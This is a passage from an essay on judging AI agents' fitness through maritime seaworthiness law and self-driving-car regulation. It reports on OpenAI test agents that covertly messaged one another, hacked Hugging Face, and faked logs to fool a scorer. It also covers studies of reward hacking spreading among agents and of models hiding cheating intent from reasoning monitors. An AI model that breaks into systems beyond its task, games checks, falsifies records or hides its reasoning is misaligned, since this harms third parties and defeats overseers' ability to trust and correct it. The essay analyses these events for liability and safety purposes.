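An old insurance case suggests when a temporary failure stops being excusable. In 1841 the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court considered a ship whose master fell too ill mid-voyage to command her. The owners' side could have found a suitable replacement in port, but the ship sailed for home without one and was lost. The trial judge had told the jury that a ship leaving port in that state was unseaworthy. The higher court described a principle under which insurers might not have to pay if the owners could have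 made a ship seaworthy again but neglected to. Nobody was at fault for the illness, but the decision to sail on with a sick master was a separate matter. A deployer that knows its agent has become unreliable, and can switch to an earlier version or stop using it, is in a similar position to the owners.

Anyone who blames a temporary fault also has to connect it to the failure, as Shaw had to connect his stroke to the collision. PocketOS would have trouble doing so. Its agent deleted the volume on 24 April, four days after Anthropic reversed the last of the changes. The agent was also running in Cursor, another company's product, and Anthropic found that the changes did not affect the API that other companies' software uses to access its models.

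## Agents that can do the task and do something else

A skilled sailor can still be unfit for a ship. In the Makedonia case, the judge thought a disabling lack of will was as bad as drunkenness. The sailor Gonzales may have been good at deck work, but he attacked a shipmate with a bottle. An AI agent can also have every ability its task requires and use them for something its deployer never wanted. Making such an agent more capable may only let it do more damage. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into a company that had no part in the test.

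### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the ExploitGym test, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on the test from 7 July, and intended most of them to work alone in sealed-off virtual computers. To measure what the models could do, the company left off many of the safeguards that its customers' agents run under.

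Three outside researchers later spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave messages for one another and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

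Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had not known about the attack while it was happening. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's first security alert came on 19 July, after agents had also gained control of part of its own research systems. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" that showed agents could now take dangerous actions "that no human directed". The public broadcaster KQED pointed out that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to break into another company's servers.

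### What the agents seemed to be after

Many of the agents could not finish their tasks honestly. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks mentioned on the message board. Some are impossible because the known weakness cannot lead to the hidden string.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the right answers without solving anything, and they could have passed by submitting them. But some had read the published paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had got the answers. The agents spent days attacking other people's systems to get round this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

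These models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Wijk and colleagues used an AI system to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It found that 97 expressed interest in the scorer, 89 expressed interest in solutions or records of other agents' attempts, and 21 expressed a wish to help peers. It classified understanding the scorer as the main motive for about 60 of the agents.

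The researchers had little time to check these classifications. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although it was one of the models that had taken part. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about.

The agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One called the attack malicious and stayed out of it, and another avoided deleting or rebooting Hugging Face's machines but kept using access it had no right to. The researchers searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

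### A cheat that spreads

The records from July cannot show how many agents would have attacked Hugging Face without seeing others do it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, that tested this kind of influence on a milder form of misconduct. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made its code pass the faulty test anyway.

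When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a record that showed its teammates' earlier work and marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Suppose a deployer tests 16 agents one at a time. If each has a 7% chance of cheating, the deployer can expect about one of them to cheat. If the same 16 then work as a team and at first act independently, there is a 69% chance that at least one cheats (1 − 0.93¹⁶). If the system accepts that cheat and the other 15 see it, about 14 of them may cheat too.

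Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. Warnings worked better when they came early. When one teammate had cheated and the record did not say whether the system had accepted the code, 61 of 80 agents cheated too. One warning from an honest agent cut that number to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. In another experiment, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning because the record showed that the system had already accepted the cheat.

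Most of these agents ran on a single OpenAI model, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Results also varied by problem and by model. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents given a second problem cheated on it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times that it could see an accepted cheat. A deployer can therefore look for a model that doesn't follow other agents in cheating, provided that it tests models alongside other agents.

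### Unfit for the post

We can apply the crew standard to the July break-in by comparing the agents with a penetration tester, whom companies hire to attack their own systems and report the weak points. She works within an agreed scope and tells the client if she cannot do what they asked. If she broke into an unrelated company to find out how her employer would mark her work, she would lose her job, however clever the intrusion was.

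Her employer would want to know her motive. Trying to pass a test is less alarming than Gonzales's violence, but it would not reassure a prudent owner, because most jobs include some check that a worker would like to pass.

The employer would also ask how honest she had been. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, an agent had faked part of the record so that it appeared to run one command while running another. The fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were small trials, in which the agents reasoned about fooling the automated scorer. The researchers saw only rare and weak signs of attempts to deceive people. For an employer, the difference between fooling a scorer and deceiving people matters less than it seems to, because people rely on the scorer to learn what an agent has done. The false log entries on the Happy Aras gave the ship's owner reason to distrust the master's other records,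 whoever he had hoped to deceive.

If an agent works with others, their influence is a poor excuse for its failures. A ship's officer who took orders from anyone who gave them would be unfit to stand a watch. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because nobody had authorised it to attack Hugging Face. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation.

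An employer would normally keep the workers who had refused to take part, but the deployer of a model has to bar all its copies, because an agent that refused had the same weights as those that joined and might have joined if OpenAI had run it again. OpenAI barred the research model by deactivating and encrypting it. It kept GPT-5.6 Sol in public use, with safeguards that were missing from the test. A prudent owner might accept that, since a crew's fitness is always judged for a particular voyage.

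### Training, safeguards and warnings

Judging the agents as equipment means starting with how OpenAI built and tested them. The outside researchers had agreed not to investigate the training or the safeguards, so most of the evidence comes from OpenAI. The company reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the systems around them. The training then reinforced this behaviour. Agents that were supposed to work separately also communicated more as the run went on. OpenAI believes this began because it had trained models to work in teams on other tasks.

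OpenAI already had a monitoring system that reads models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running on these tests. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI also designed a new test after the incident and found that using ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. These figures would give an injured person a good start on proposing a reasonable alternative design, which one test for design defects requires.

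A hundredfold reduction might still leave too much risk. If one agent in ten would otherwise attack something, one in 1,000 still would, or 20 out of 20,000. A single agent started the main message board in July, and the others soon found it.

OpenAI also had some warning. In late May, one of its teams had noticed an agent using a message board and agents gaining forbidden internet access. On 4 July, heavy activity by agents knocked out the shared software they were using to communicate. OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted the tests within days. The company says the leaders handling that outage did not know about the message board. But according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their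 test environments.

Most of the company's remedies are engineering fixes. It is isolating its test computers more strictly and requires monitoring for all tests of this kind on its stronger models. But it is also training models to report broken tasks, stop safely and distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them. An employer would ask much the same of a new recruit, so part of the redesign changes the agent's disposition.

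### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the suit accuses the company of unfair and unlawful business practices, deceiving the public and obstructing the state's investigation. According to the suit, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

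The state's case concerns what OpenAI did, and doesn't depend on what the agents intended. AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the allegation that OpenAI tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public". Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) adds that the state wants a court to order changes at the company, which is closer to demanding a redesign than to claiming compensation. By relying on the law of business practices, California also avoids the gap that Ramakrishnan found in product liability, which may not cover a model that its developer uses but never sells.

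OpenAI replied that the suit targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab", according to the summary in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). This could help either side. If no company knows how to train such behaviour out of its models, California will find it harder to show that OpenAI should have built a better one. But if every company knows about the problem, OpenAI should have expected it, and could have monitored the tests even without a solution.

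### A model that stayed in port

OpenAI made its next decision of this kind before any reported harm. On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

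Both standards support that decision. An employer would not hire a capable applicant who lied and exceeded her authority in trials, and a manufacturer should not sell a product that fails its own safety tests. The standards differ on what should happen next, since an employer would look for someone else while a manufacturer would correct the design. For a model, these can be the same step, because retraining changes the weights and in effect produces a different candidate. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A deployer would need new test results for that model, because neither its predecessor's failure nor the similar name shows how it will behave.

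### Does motive help with prediction?

Asking what an agent is trying to do may help a deployer predict what it will do next, although Andrew Ferguson of the FTC rejects talk of agents' "wills and desires".

The July attack is good evidence that this helps. If the agents' only goal had been to get the right answers, they would have had no reason to continue once they could generate them. Their reasoning about a suspicious scorer explains why they continued for days and looked for records of earlier test runs. It also suggests that similar trouble is likely wherever an agent faces a task it cannot honestly complete, even one unrelated to hacking.

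Vaid's experiments support the same conclusion. In one, 96% of agents copied a cheat that the record marked as accepted. The share fell to 68% when the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author. The agents saw the same code in both cases, so learning a new method cannot explain the difference. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission, although having a working method in front of them seems to matter too, since 68% copied the cheat even after the reversal.

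But there is also strong evidence that agents' written reasons can omit the real causes of their actions. Vaid cites research in which developers penalised models for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, and the models learned to cheat while hiding that intention in their reasoning. Most of the July agents that recognised the attack as wrong joined it anyway, so their ethical doubts were also a poor predictor of their conduct.

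Circumstances often predicted behaviour better than anything resembling character. Adding one sentence saying that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests led 30 of 68 agents to cheat when working alone. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. A deployer can therefore undo much of this influence by starting a new session, an option a shipowner doesn't have with a sailor.

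Describing an agent's motive is useful when it gives a tester something to check. If an agent seems to be trying to satisfy a scorer, the tester can change what the scorer rewards, tell the agent, and see whether its behaviour changes. Calling the agent a rogue doesn't suggest a test like this. Wijk and colleagues could not run such a test on the model behind most of the July attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and said that its own researchers could not use it either.

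## Self-steering ships and cars

A self-steering ship or car does work that the law has always assigned to a particular person, the master or the driver. If it makes a mistake, someone has to decide whether the cause was bad navigation or faulty equipment. Maritime lawyers have mostly debated this question before any accident has brought it to court. Car regulators have already had to classify self-steering cars, and they treat them as both drivers and equipment.

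### A passage plan written by software

Sir Nigel Teare, who tried the CMA CGM Libra case, raised the question for ships in a 2023 address to the Association of Average Adjusters, whose members work out how to share salvage costs and similar losses. Baird Maritime's *AI and automated ships pose new challenges in casualty liability* reports that he saw no reason to exempt crewless ships from needing a passage plan, and expected that computers might write them. He asked what would happen if a fault in software the owner had bought made a plan defective.

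Another judge, Sir Richard Aikens, had already suggested an answer. In *Autonomous vessels*, Aikens examined whether the Hague-Visby Rules, an amended version of the Hague Rules, would work for cargo on ships like the Yara Birkeland, a Norwegian container ship built for autonomous operation. According to Teare, Aikens thought the owner could deny any breach of due diligence because the fault arose before the ship came under the owner's control, or "orbit". Teare agreed. The owner would still have to monitor the software with care and skill after acquiring it, but Teare suspected that negligence in monitoring would be difficult to prove.

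The Muncaster Castle case supports this answer, because the Lords said that a carrier is not responsible for a shipbuilder's hidden carelessness. But a passage plan is new for each voyage. Suppose an owner buys planning software in January, and a bug makes it ignore some warnings about shallow water. In May the software writes a plan for leaving Xiamen. The bug existed before the purchase, but the plan was written months after it. In the Libra case, the owners had left the planning to their master and officers, and Lord Hamblen held the owners responsible for anything done badly in that work. An owner that gives the work to a program has a better excuse for not knowing about the bug, but it may still have been careless in letting the ship leave with a plan that no competent person had checked.

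Software also changes after delivery. If the bug arrives in an update that the supplier installs while the ship is in port, the supplier resembles the fitter who left the nuts loose on the Muncaster Castle, and the carrier was held responsible for that fitter's mistake. A carrier could reply that it received the update as a finished product, like a spare part, and that it isn't responsible for a manufacturer's mistakes. No court seems to have decided which comparison is right.

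The same difficulty would arise if a court applied Aikens's reasoning to AI agents by analogy. A company that bought a coding agent would not be liable for mistakes the developer made in training it, but would have to monitor its performance. The company might also be liable for later updates, although a developer can change an agent overnight without asking its customers. The firms using Claude Code in March 2026 had no chance to inspect the change that made it discard its own reasoning, so it would be harsh to hold them liable for that change by treating Anthropic as their repairer.

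### Negligent navigation by a computer

Teare also said that if a computer's error at sea comes from a defect in the software, the ship would presumably be unseaworthy, though the owner would be in breach only if it could and should have found the defect before the voyage. But if the artificial intelligence simply makes a mistake, a court might well treat the mistake as negligent navigation, as if the officer of the watch had made it. The nautical fault exception could then excuse the carrier.

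Suppose a ship steers itself onto a rock, ruining $5 million worth of cargo. If engineers find a hidden bug, the carrier argues that it exercised due diligence, and if they find only a mistake, it argues nautical fault, so the cargo owner could easily lose either way. The defenses differ mainly in what the carrier has to prove. To show due diligence, it needs evidence of how it chose, tested and monitored the software. To rely on nautical fault, it needs to show only that the mistake was one of navigation, unless the cargo owner can prove that the ship was already unfit when it sailed.

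Carey (2026), in *Carriage of Goods and Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, doubts that the exception would apply. The exception covers the acts of a master, mariner, pilot or servant of the carrier, and software cannot be a servant unless the law makes it a legal person. Carey would treat the error as a system failure, which may indicate unseaworthiness or a latent defect. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce reasoned similarly when it ruled out vicarious liability for AI.

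The reason for the exception also applies poorly to software. Judges used to justify it by saying that an owner on land could not control how the crew navigated. But the owner of a self-steering ship chooses the navigation system, can test it in a simulator before departure, and may employ someone to watch it for the whole voyage. Carey notes that two later conventions on sea cargo, the Hamburg Rules and the Rotterdam Rules, dropped the exception, so extending it to computers would be controversial.

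Teare's distinction between a defect and a mistake is also hard to apply to a neural network. A conventional program may contain a line that does something its author did not intend, but there is no such line in a network that mistakes a fishing boat for a wave. All the numbers that produced the mistake were in the network when the ship sailed, which suggests a defect. But the network may be as good as anyone could have made it, and competent officers also sometimes misjudge what they see. Teare expected software engineers to give expert evidence on such points and found the prospect depressing.

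Those engineers could give more useful evidence by testing how often the system repeats the mistake. Suppose they replay the ship's approach to the fishing boat 1,000 times in a simulator, with small changes in the waves and light. If the system hits the boat 900 times, no prudent owner would have sailed with it. If it hits the boat once, and good officers do no better, the collision looks more like a competent officer's occasional error. Software would then have a rough equivalent of Mr Justice Hewson's "wide gulf" between casual negligence and inefficiency, although Carey's objection to using the nautical fault exception would remain.

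A carrier might instead call a software fault a latent defect. Carey is unsure whether that exception covers software, partly because ship insurance policies limit the term to physical defects that cause physical damage. The argument is stronger for a fault that harms the cargo without endangering the ship, such as one in a refrigeration control system. A carrier that had run diagnostic tests and kept the software updated and secure might succeed with it in such a case. Carey cites an argument that a carrier can't fairly be expected to check all the code itself.

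### Should judges read the algorithm?

*Seaworthiness and Autonomous Ships* (So and Sooksripaisarnkit, 2021) argues that the reform the doctrine of seaworthiness needs depends on how much the ship does for itself. If seafarers on board remain in charge, the paper recommends keeping the existing rules and training the crew in information technology and cybersecurity. If people steer the ship from shore, courts and surveyors should consider conditions on shore as well as on board. If the ship makes its own decisions, judges should examine its algorithms to decide whether it is fit for the voyage.

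They recognise that judges may be unable to do this, because nobody may be able to explain why a complex AI system made a particular decision. They would therefore require fully autonomous ships to use transparent and explainable algorithms.

They discuss *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, a Singapore case about cryptocurrency, to show how courts might assess a program. After an error on a trading platform, a customer's automated program made 13 trades at about 250 times the usual exchange rate. The trial judge asked what the programmer had known when he wrote the program, and most of the appeal judges agreed with that approach. Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked whether a reasonable trader who learned of the trades would have seen that something had gone fundamentally wrong.

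The majority's approach suits a program that always gives the same output for the same input, as this one did. It is less useful for a navigation system that was trained on millions of examples, because its programmers may never have anticipated the situation in which it fails. Mance's question is closer to the crew standard and does not require anyone to have foreseen that situation. A court could ask whether a competent officer would have realised that the ship's position made no sense.

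So and Sooksripaisarnkit make the judge's task harder than it needs to be. The Admiralty Court found the master of the Happy Aras incompetent without knowing why he missed his turn. A court can likewise judge a navigation system by its conduct, and it can also have experts rerun the system. An explanation would help show whether the failure is likely to recur, but a ship can be unfit even if nobody can explain the fault.

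### The master on shore

Under most plans for ships without crews, people would supervise the ships from a remote operations centre. Carey expects courts to treat these operators as the functional equivalent of crew. If so, a ship would be seaworthy only if its operators were competent and there were enough of them. An operator with excellent certificates could still be unfit through drink, illness or lack of will. The carrier would also have to take reasonable care over the centre's security and backup systems.

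One person may supervise several ships. Carey cites a March 2026 report of one technician supervising three at once. Suppose each ship needs its operator's full attention for six minutes in every hour, at unpredictable times. While the operator of three ships is dealing with one, there is a 19% chance at any moment that at least one other also needs attention (1 − 0.9²). With ten ships, the chance is 61% (1 − 0.9⁹). Storms and communications failures would make this worse because they affect many ships together. The Hongkong Fir had too few experienced engineers for her old engines, and a fleet could have too few operators for its software. The same calculation would apply to an engineer who approves commands from ten coding agents.

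Even an operator with only one ship may not watch it well. Carey quotes the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch, which wrote in its report for 2024 that humans "do not make good monitors" and will find other things to do if they are bored. If a navigation system needs help only once a month, its operator may be least ready to step in when it does.

Having nobody on board could itself make a ship unseaworthy, a possibility Carey raised in *All Hands off Deck?* (2017) and returns to in the later paper. With no crew to close Lord Hamblen's open porthole, the owner would have to prevent more faults before departure or fit machinery that can deal with them at sea.

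Carey argues that a carrier that hires another company to run the centre remains responsible for that company's care in making the ship seaworthy, but the carrier may not recover all its losses from the company. Under a standard contract from the shipping association BIMCO, a manager is liable only if its negligence or wilful default was the sole cause of the loss, and its liability is usually limited to ten times its annual fee. If the fee is $200,000 and the manager's negligence alone ruins $5 million of cargo, the carrier can recover at most $2 million under that limit.

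### The IMO's two kinds of agent

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping safety, adopted a code for autonomous ships in May 2026. It took effect on 1 July, but countries do not have to apply it. The code covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). In *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the IMO says it expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032.

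The IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) defines an "agent" as a human or software that performs or supervises control actions, but it checks the two differently. Remote operators must be at least as qualified as an international convention requires seafarers to be. Software must have a clearly defined range of operating conditions and be tested throughout its life. An update that might make it less stable or secure can require a new survey. The system must also log enough data to reconstruct its decisions and keep the data for at least 30 days.

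Under the code, every ship must have a human master who can intervene. The master may be on shore, but if anyone is on board, the master should be there too. These rules also affect Teare's question, because a navigation system may write a voyage plan but cannot use it until the master has verified and approved it. If a careful master would have noticed that a warning about a shoal was missing, the carrier could hardly rely on the bug having been in the software when the carrier bought it. The code deals with safety and does not decide who pays for damaged cargo, but Carey, writing before it was adopted, expected courts to use it when deciding what a reasonable operator would have done.

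Working from a draft, Friedman sees a contradiction in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026) between calling a function autonomous and requiring humans to oversee it. The requirement limits how autonomous a ship can be, but it fits what the industry is planning. MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) describes a study for a very large ore carrier whose bridge would be empty only in low-risk conditions, such as the open ocean. People would presumably be on the bridge in port approaches, where the Libra ran aground.

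The European Union wants to treat some of this AI more like ordinary equipment. In the European Commission's *Union submission to the 111th session* (2026), the Commission and the member states proposed performance standards for AI in radar, electronic charts and similar devices. Manufacturers would have to show that their products met the standards before authorities approved them. According to the proposal, an AI system may be highly reliable in the conditions it was trained on but fail in extreme weather or when it meets an unfamiliar design of ship. A navigation officer's certificate gives some assurance that its holder can cope with unfamiliar ships, but a machine's good results in familiar conditions give much less.

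### A driver that is also a part

In February 2016, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, told Google in a letter that it would treat the self-driving system as the driver of a car the company was designing without a steering wheel or pedals. Federal safety rules defined the driver as the occupant sitting immediately behind the steering control, which this car would not have. NHTSA wrote that if no occupant could drive the car, it was more reasonable to identify the driver as "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving".

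The same letter described the system as an item of motor vehicle equipment. Calling it the driver allowed NHTSA to make sense of rules about what a driver must be able to see or control, but it did not help with every rule. The brake standard required a control operated by foot, which a computer could not do, so Google would have needed an exemption or a rule change.

The letter interpreted vehicle safety standards and did not decide who would pay after a crash, so it is not a finding that software has a driver's legal duties. But it does show that a regulator can call a system a driver for one purpose and a part for another. American states and the federal government have since treated self-driving cars this way.

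### Careful and competent

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government's safety principles must aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That is more demanding than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. The principles must also aim to make British roads safer overall than they would be without these cars.

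Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company must take responsibility for how each authorised model drives, and regulators can fine the company, order changes or withdraw the authorisation. The person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for most driving offences while the car is driving itself. Under a 2018 law, the insurer compensates people injured by an insured car that was driving itself, and can then claim from whoever was responsible. An injured pedestrian therefore does not have to prove what a careful driver would have done or find a defect in the software. Britain uses the crew standard to decide whether the car may be on the road, but not whether the victim receives compensation.

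In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped an empty Waymo driverless taxi after it made an illegal U-turn, but they could not write a ticket because there was no driver. Under a state law that took effect in July 2026, police can instead send the company a notice that its car broke a traffic rule, and the company must report the notice to the state's motor vehicle department.

A traffic notice records a single act, regardless of its cause or whether anyone was hurt. That makes it easy to issue, but it gives the company's engineers only a starting point. A human driver who gets a ticket may be more careful next time, but a self-driving car will make the same illegal turn until someone changes the software or keeps the car away from that junction. The department can learn more by looking through the collected notices for turns that many cars get wrong.

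### Faults that a fleet shares

NHTSA can investigate whether a fault creates an unreasonable safety risk, and the manufacturer of a defective vehicle must recall it and provide a remedy. For a self-driving car, the remedy is often a software update, so a recalled car may not need to go to a garage.

Waymo's first recall followed two collisions in Phoenix in December 2023. A tow truck was pulling a pickup truck backwards, at an angle across two lanes. A Waymo car wrongly predicted where the pickup would go and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. If two human drivers had done this, we would probably treat it as a coincidence. Because the cars ran the same software, the second collision was strong evidence that any car in the fleet would have made the same mistake, and Waymo updated them all.

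Sometimes comparing a driverless car with a human driver is enough to identify a defect, without a large set of crash statistics. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. A careful driver might also have hit her, but would have stopped and looked for her before moving again. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded after a collision.

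A recall doesn't guarantee that a fault is gone. In Austin, Waymo's cars repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The school district reported further incidents after the company had updated its software, and Waymo issued a recall in December 2025. A competent driver who knows the rule about school buses can apply it to a bus parked at an awkward angle or partly behind a van, but an engineer who fixes the software for one arrangement has to test many others before assuming the car will stop for them too.

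### Waymo's average and its closed freeway

Waymo has strong evidence that its cars are safer overall than human drivers. Fortune reported in November 2026 that, in the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That count includes crashes caused by other people, so it is not a measure of the cars' mistakes alone. The evidence on deaths is much weaker. American drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so they would be expected to have only about three over the same distance, too few for a precise comparison.

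On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries, but paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Its cars kept running on city streets, where they gave more than half a million rides a week.

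The 82% figure and the ban are compatible. The company's analysis ran only to June and counted only crashes with injuries, so it would not have included these incidents even if they had happened earlier. Waymo also did not open freeway rides to the public until November 2025, so most of the 270 million miles were driven on slower streets.

Even a fault that hurts people may barely change a self-driving fleet's average crash rate. Suppose the fleet had 90 injury crashes, 82% fewer than the 500 that comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance. If a fault shared by its cars then caused 20 more, the fleet would have 110, still 78% fewer than the human drivers. A regulator who looked only at the average might not notice the fault. Under Abbott's proposal, the company running the fleet would qualify for the negligence standard, but a court would still ask whether a reasonable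 driver would have made each mistake.

The crew standard works better here for judging individual acts. A careful and competent driver does not steer around police cars blocking a road, and we can say so even though no one was hurt. But that judgement does not explain why the software did it. The software may have failed to recognise the patrol cars, misinterpreted why they were there or given too much weight to keeping moving. Engineers have to find the cause before they can say whether the same fault could occur at a fire or a parade.

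Looking only for defects can also lead to a bad decision. Suppose a fleet has nine injury crashes a month where human drivers would have 50, and a newly discovered freeway fault is likely to cause five more. If the regulator suspends the whole fleet and all the passengers switch to human drivers, expected injury crashes rise from 14 to 50 a month. If it bars the cars only from freeways, and freeway rides are a small share of the total, it avoids the five crashes and keeps most of the benefit. Suspending the whole fleet could still be right if the fault might kill many people at once, or if nobody knew where else it would appear.

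California's restriction resembles a finding that a ship is fit for some voyages but not others. It also gives the company time to find a remedy, which may take a while. The car news site Carscoops reported in November 2026 that Waymo had issued two safety recalls on the same day, and one still had no fix by the end of the month.

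## What should be checked before an agent is deployed

California restricted Waymo's cars after they had entered a closed stretch of freeway. Shipping law puts more weight on what the owner did before departure. An owner that proves due diligence, such as care in choosing the captain, may not have to pay for lost cargo even if its crew was unfit.

### Choosing a master

In the Eurasian Dream case, Mr Justice Cresswell set out what a shipowner has to prove, and the Admiralty Court quoted his list in the Happy Aras case. The owner must show that it took care to appoint generally competent people by inspecting their documents, interviewing them and asking previous employers about them. It must also show that it considered whether the master was competent for the particular ship and voyage, and that it kept giving him and the crew the instruction and supervision they reasonably needed.

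The point about the particular ship comes partly from *The Farrandoc*, the Canadian case of the engineer who opened the wrong valve. The judge thought that a careful employer, told that a man had a certificate, "would scarcely fail to make further inquiries" about his ability and experience. The employer would also ask how well that experience suited this ship and make sure the man learned about her unusual features. A certificate is good evidence that an engineer understands pumps and valves, but it doesn't show whether he knows which valve on the Farrandoc lets in water.

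On supervision, Cresswell quoted Lord Brandon's description in *The Marion* (1984) of how shipping companies check on their ships. A superintendent might make regular or random visits in port, go through everything in the chart room, or have its contents brought ashore for inspection. Lord Brandon accepted that methods varied with the size of the company, its ships and its trade.

The owner of the Happy Aras seemed at first to have a reasonable case. Captain Gokay Mutlu, who owned and managed the company, stated in writing that the master had worked for him for three years and received positive evaluations. The master had served on ships of similar size, was qualified to command ocean-going ships and had a certificate in managing a bridge team. Another company, Tango Shipping, had given him a good reference.

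Registrar Davison held that this fell "a long way short of demonstrating due diligence". The owner had produced the certificates, but Cresswell had already warned that certificates might not be enough. Mutlu gave no details of the evaluations, so Davison could not assess them. The owner did not disclose the reference and offered no evidence of supervision of the kinds Lord Brandon had described. Nobody could cross-examine Mutlu, because unconnected criminal proceedings prevented him from leaving Turkey and the Turkish authorities do not let witnesses testify by video to courts abroad.

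The owner may have been more careful than it managed to prove, but it had the burden of proof. The master's three years of service may even have counted against the owner, since that was plenty of time to find out how he worked. If missing position fixes were normal on his ships, a superintendent who opened the deck log in port would have seen the gaps.

### A benchmark score as a certificate

Like an officer's certificate, an AI agent's benchmark score is evidence of general ability, obtained under standard conditions that may be very different from the job. Rabanser and colleagues point out that benchmarks typically report one score from one run in a fixed environment, while real companies move their databases and change their data formats. One of their examples is OpenAI's Operator, which seemed capable in internal assessments but then bought something without the user's confirmation.

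Suppose a coding agent solves 90% of the problems in a programming benchmark. If none of them involves a failed login and a stray password, the score is almost no evidence about the kind of failure PocketOS suffered. The 10% it failed may also matter more in some jobs than in others. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks can be a useful assistant, because a person checks its work, but may be unacceptable when it works unsupervised.

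The deployer can test whether the agent is fit for this particular job in a copy of its own system with dummy data and the same permissions. It leaves a file the agent can read, containing a decoy password that can be used to delete storage. It then gives the agent ordinary tasks, makes some logins fail, and counts how often the agent uses the password. The deployer should also delete a volume on purpose and time the recovery. PocketOS would have learned from this test that deleting a volume also deleted its backups.

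Even after 300 clean runs in such a trial, the agent's misuse rate could still be as high as about 1%. If the agent is likely to be locked out near a stray password 20 times a year, that rate would mean one misuse every five years. Lowering that figure to one every 50 years would take about 3,000 clean runs. Removing the password might take ten minutes and would also protect the company from its next agent.

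### Checking the agent as a product

Product engineers look for precautions like removing the password. They first specify what the product must do, what it must never do and the conditions in which it has to work. In a hazard analysis, they pick a harm, such as losing the live database, and work backwards through everything that could cause it. An agent could delete the database, but so could a tired engineer, a faulty script or a storage provider that closes the wrong account. For each cause, the engineers ask what would stop it. Rabanser and colleagues note that the US nuclear regulator models thousands of potential failures in reactors.

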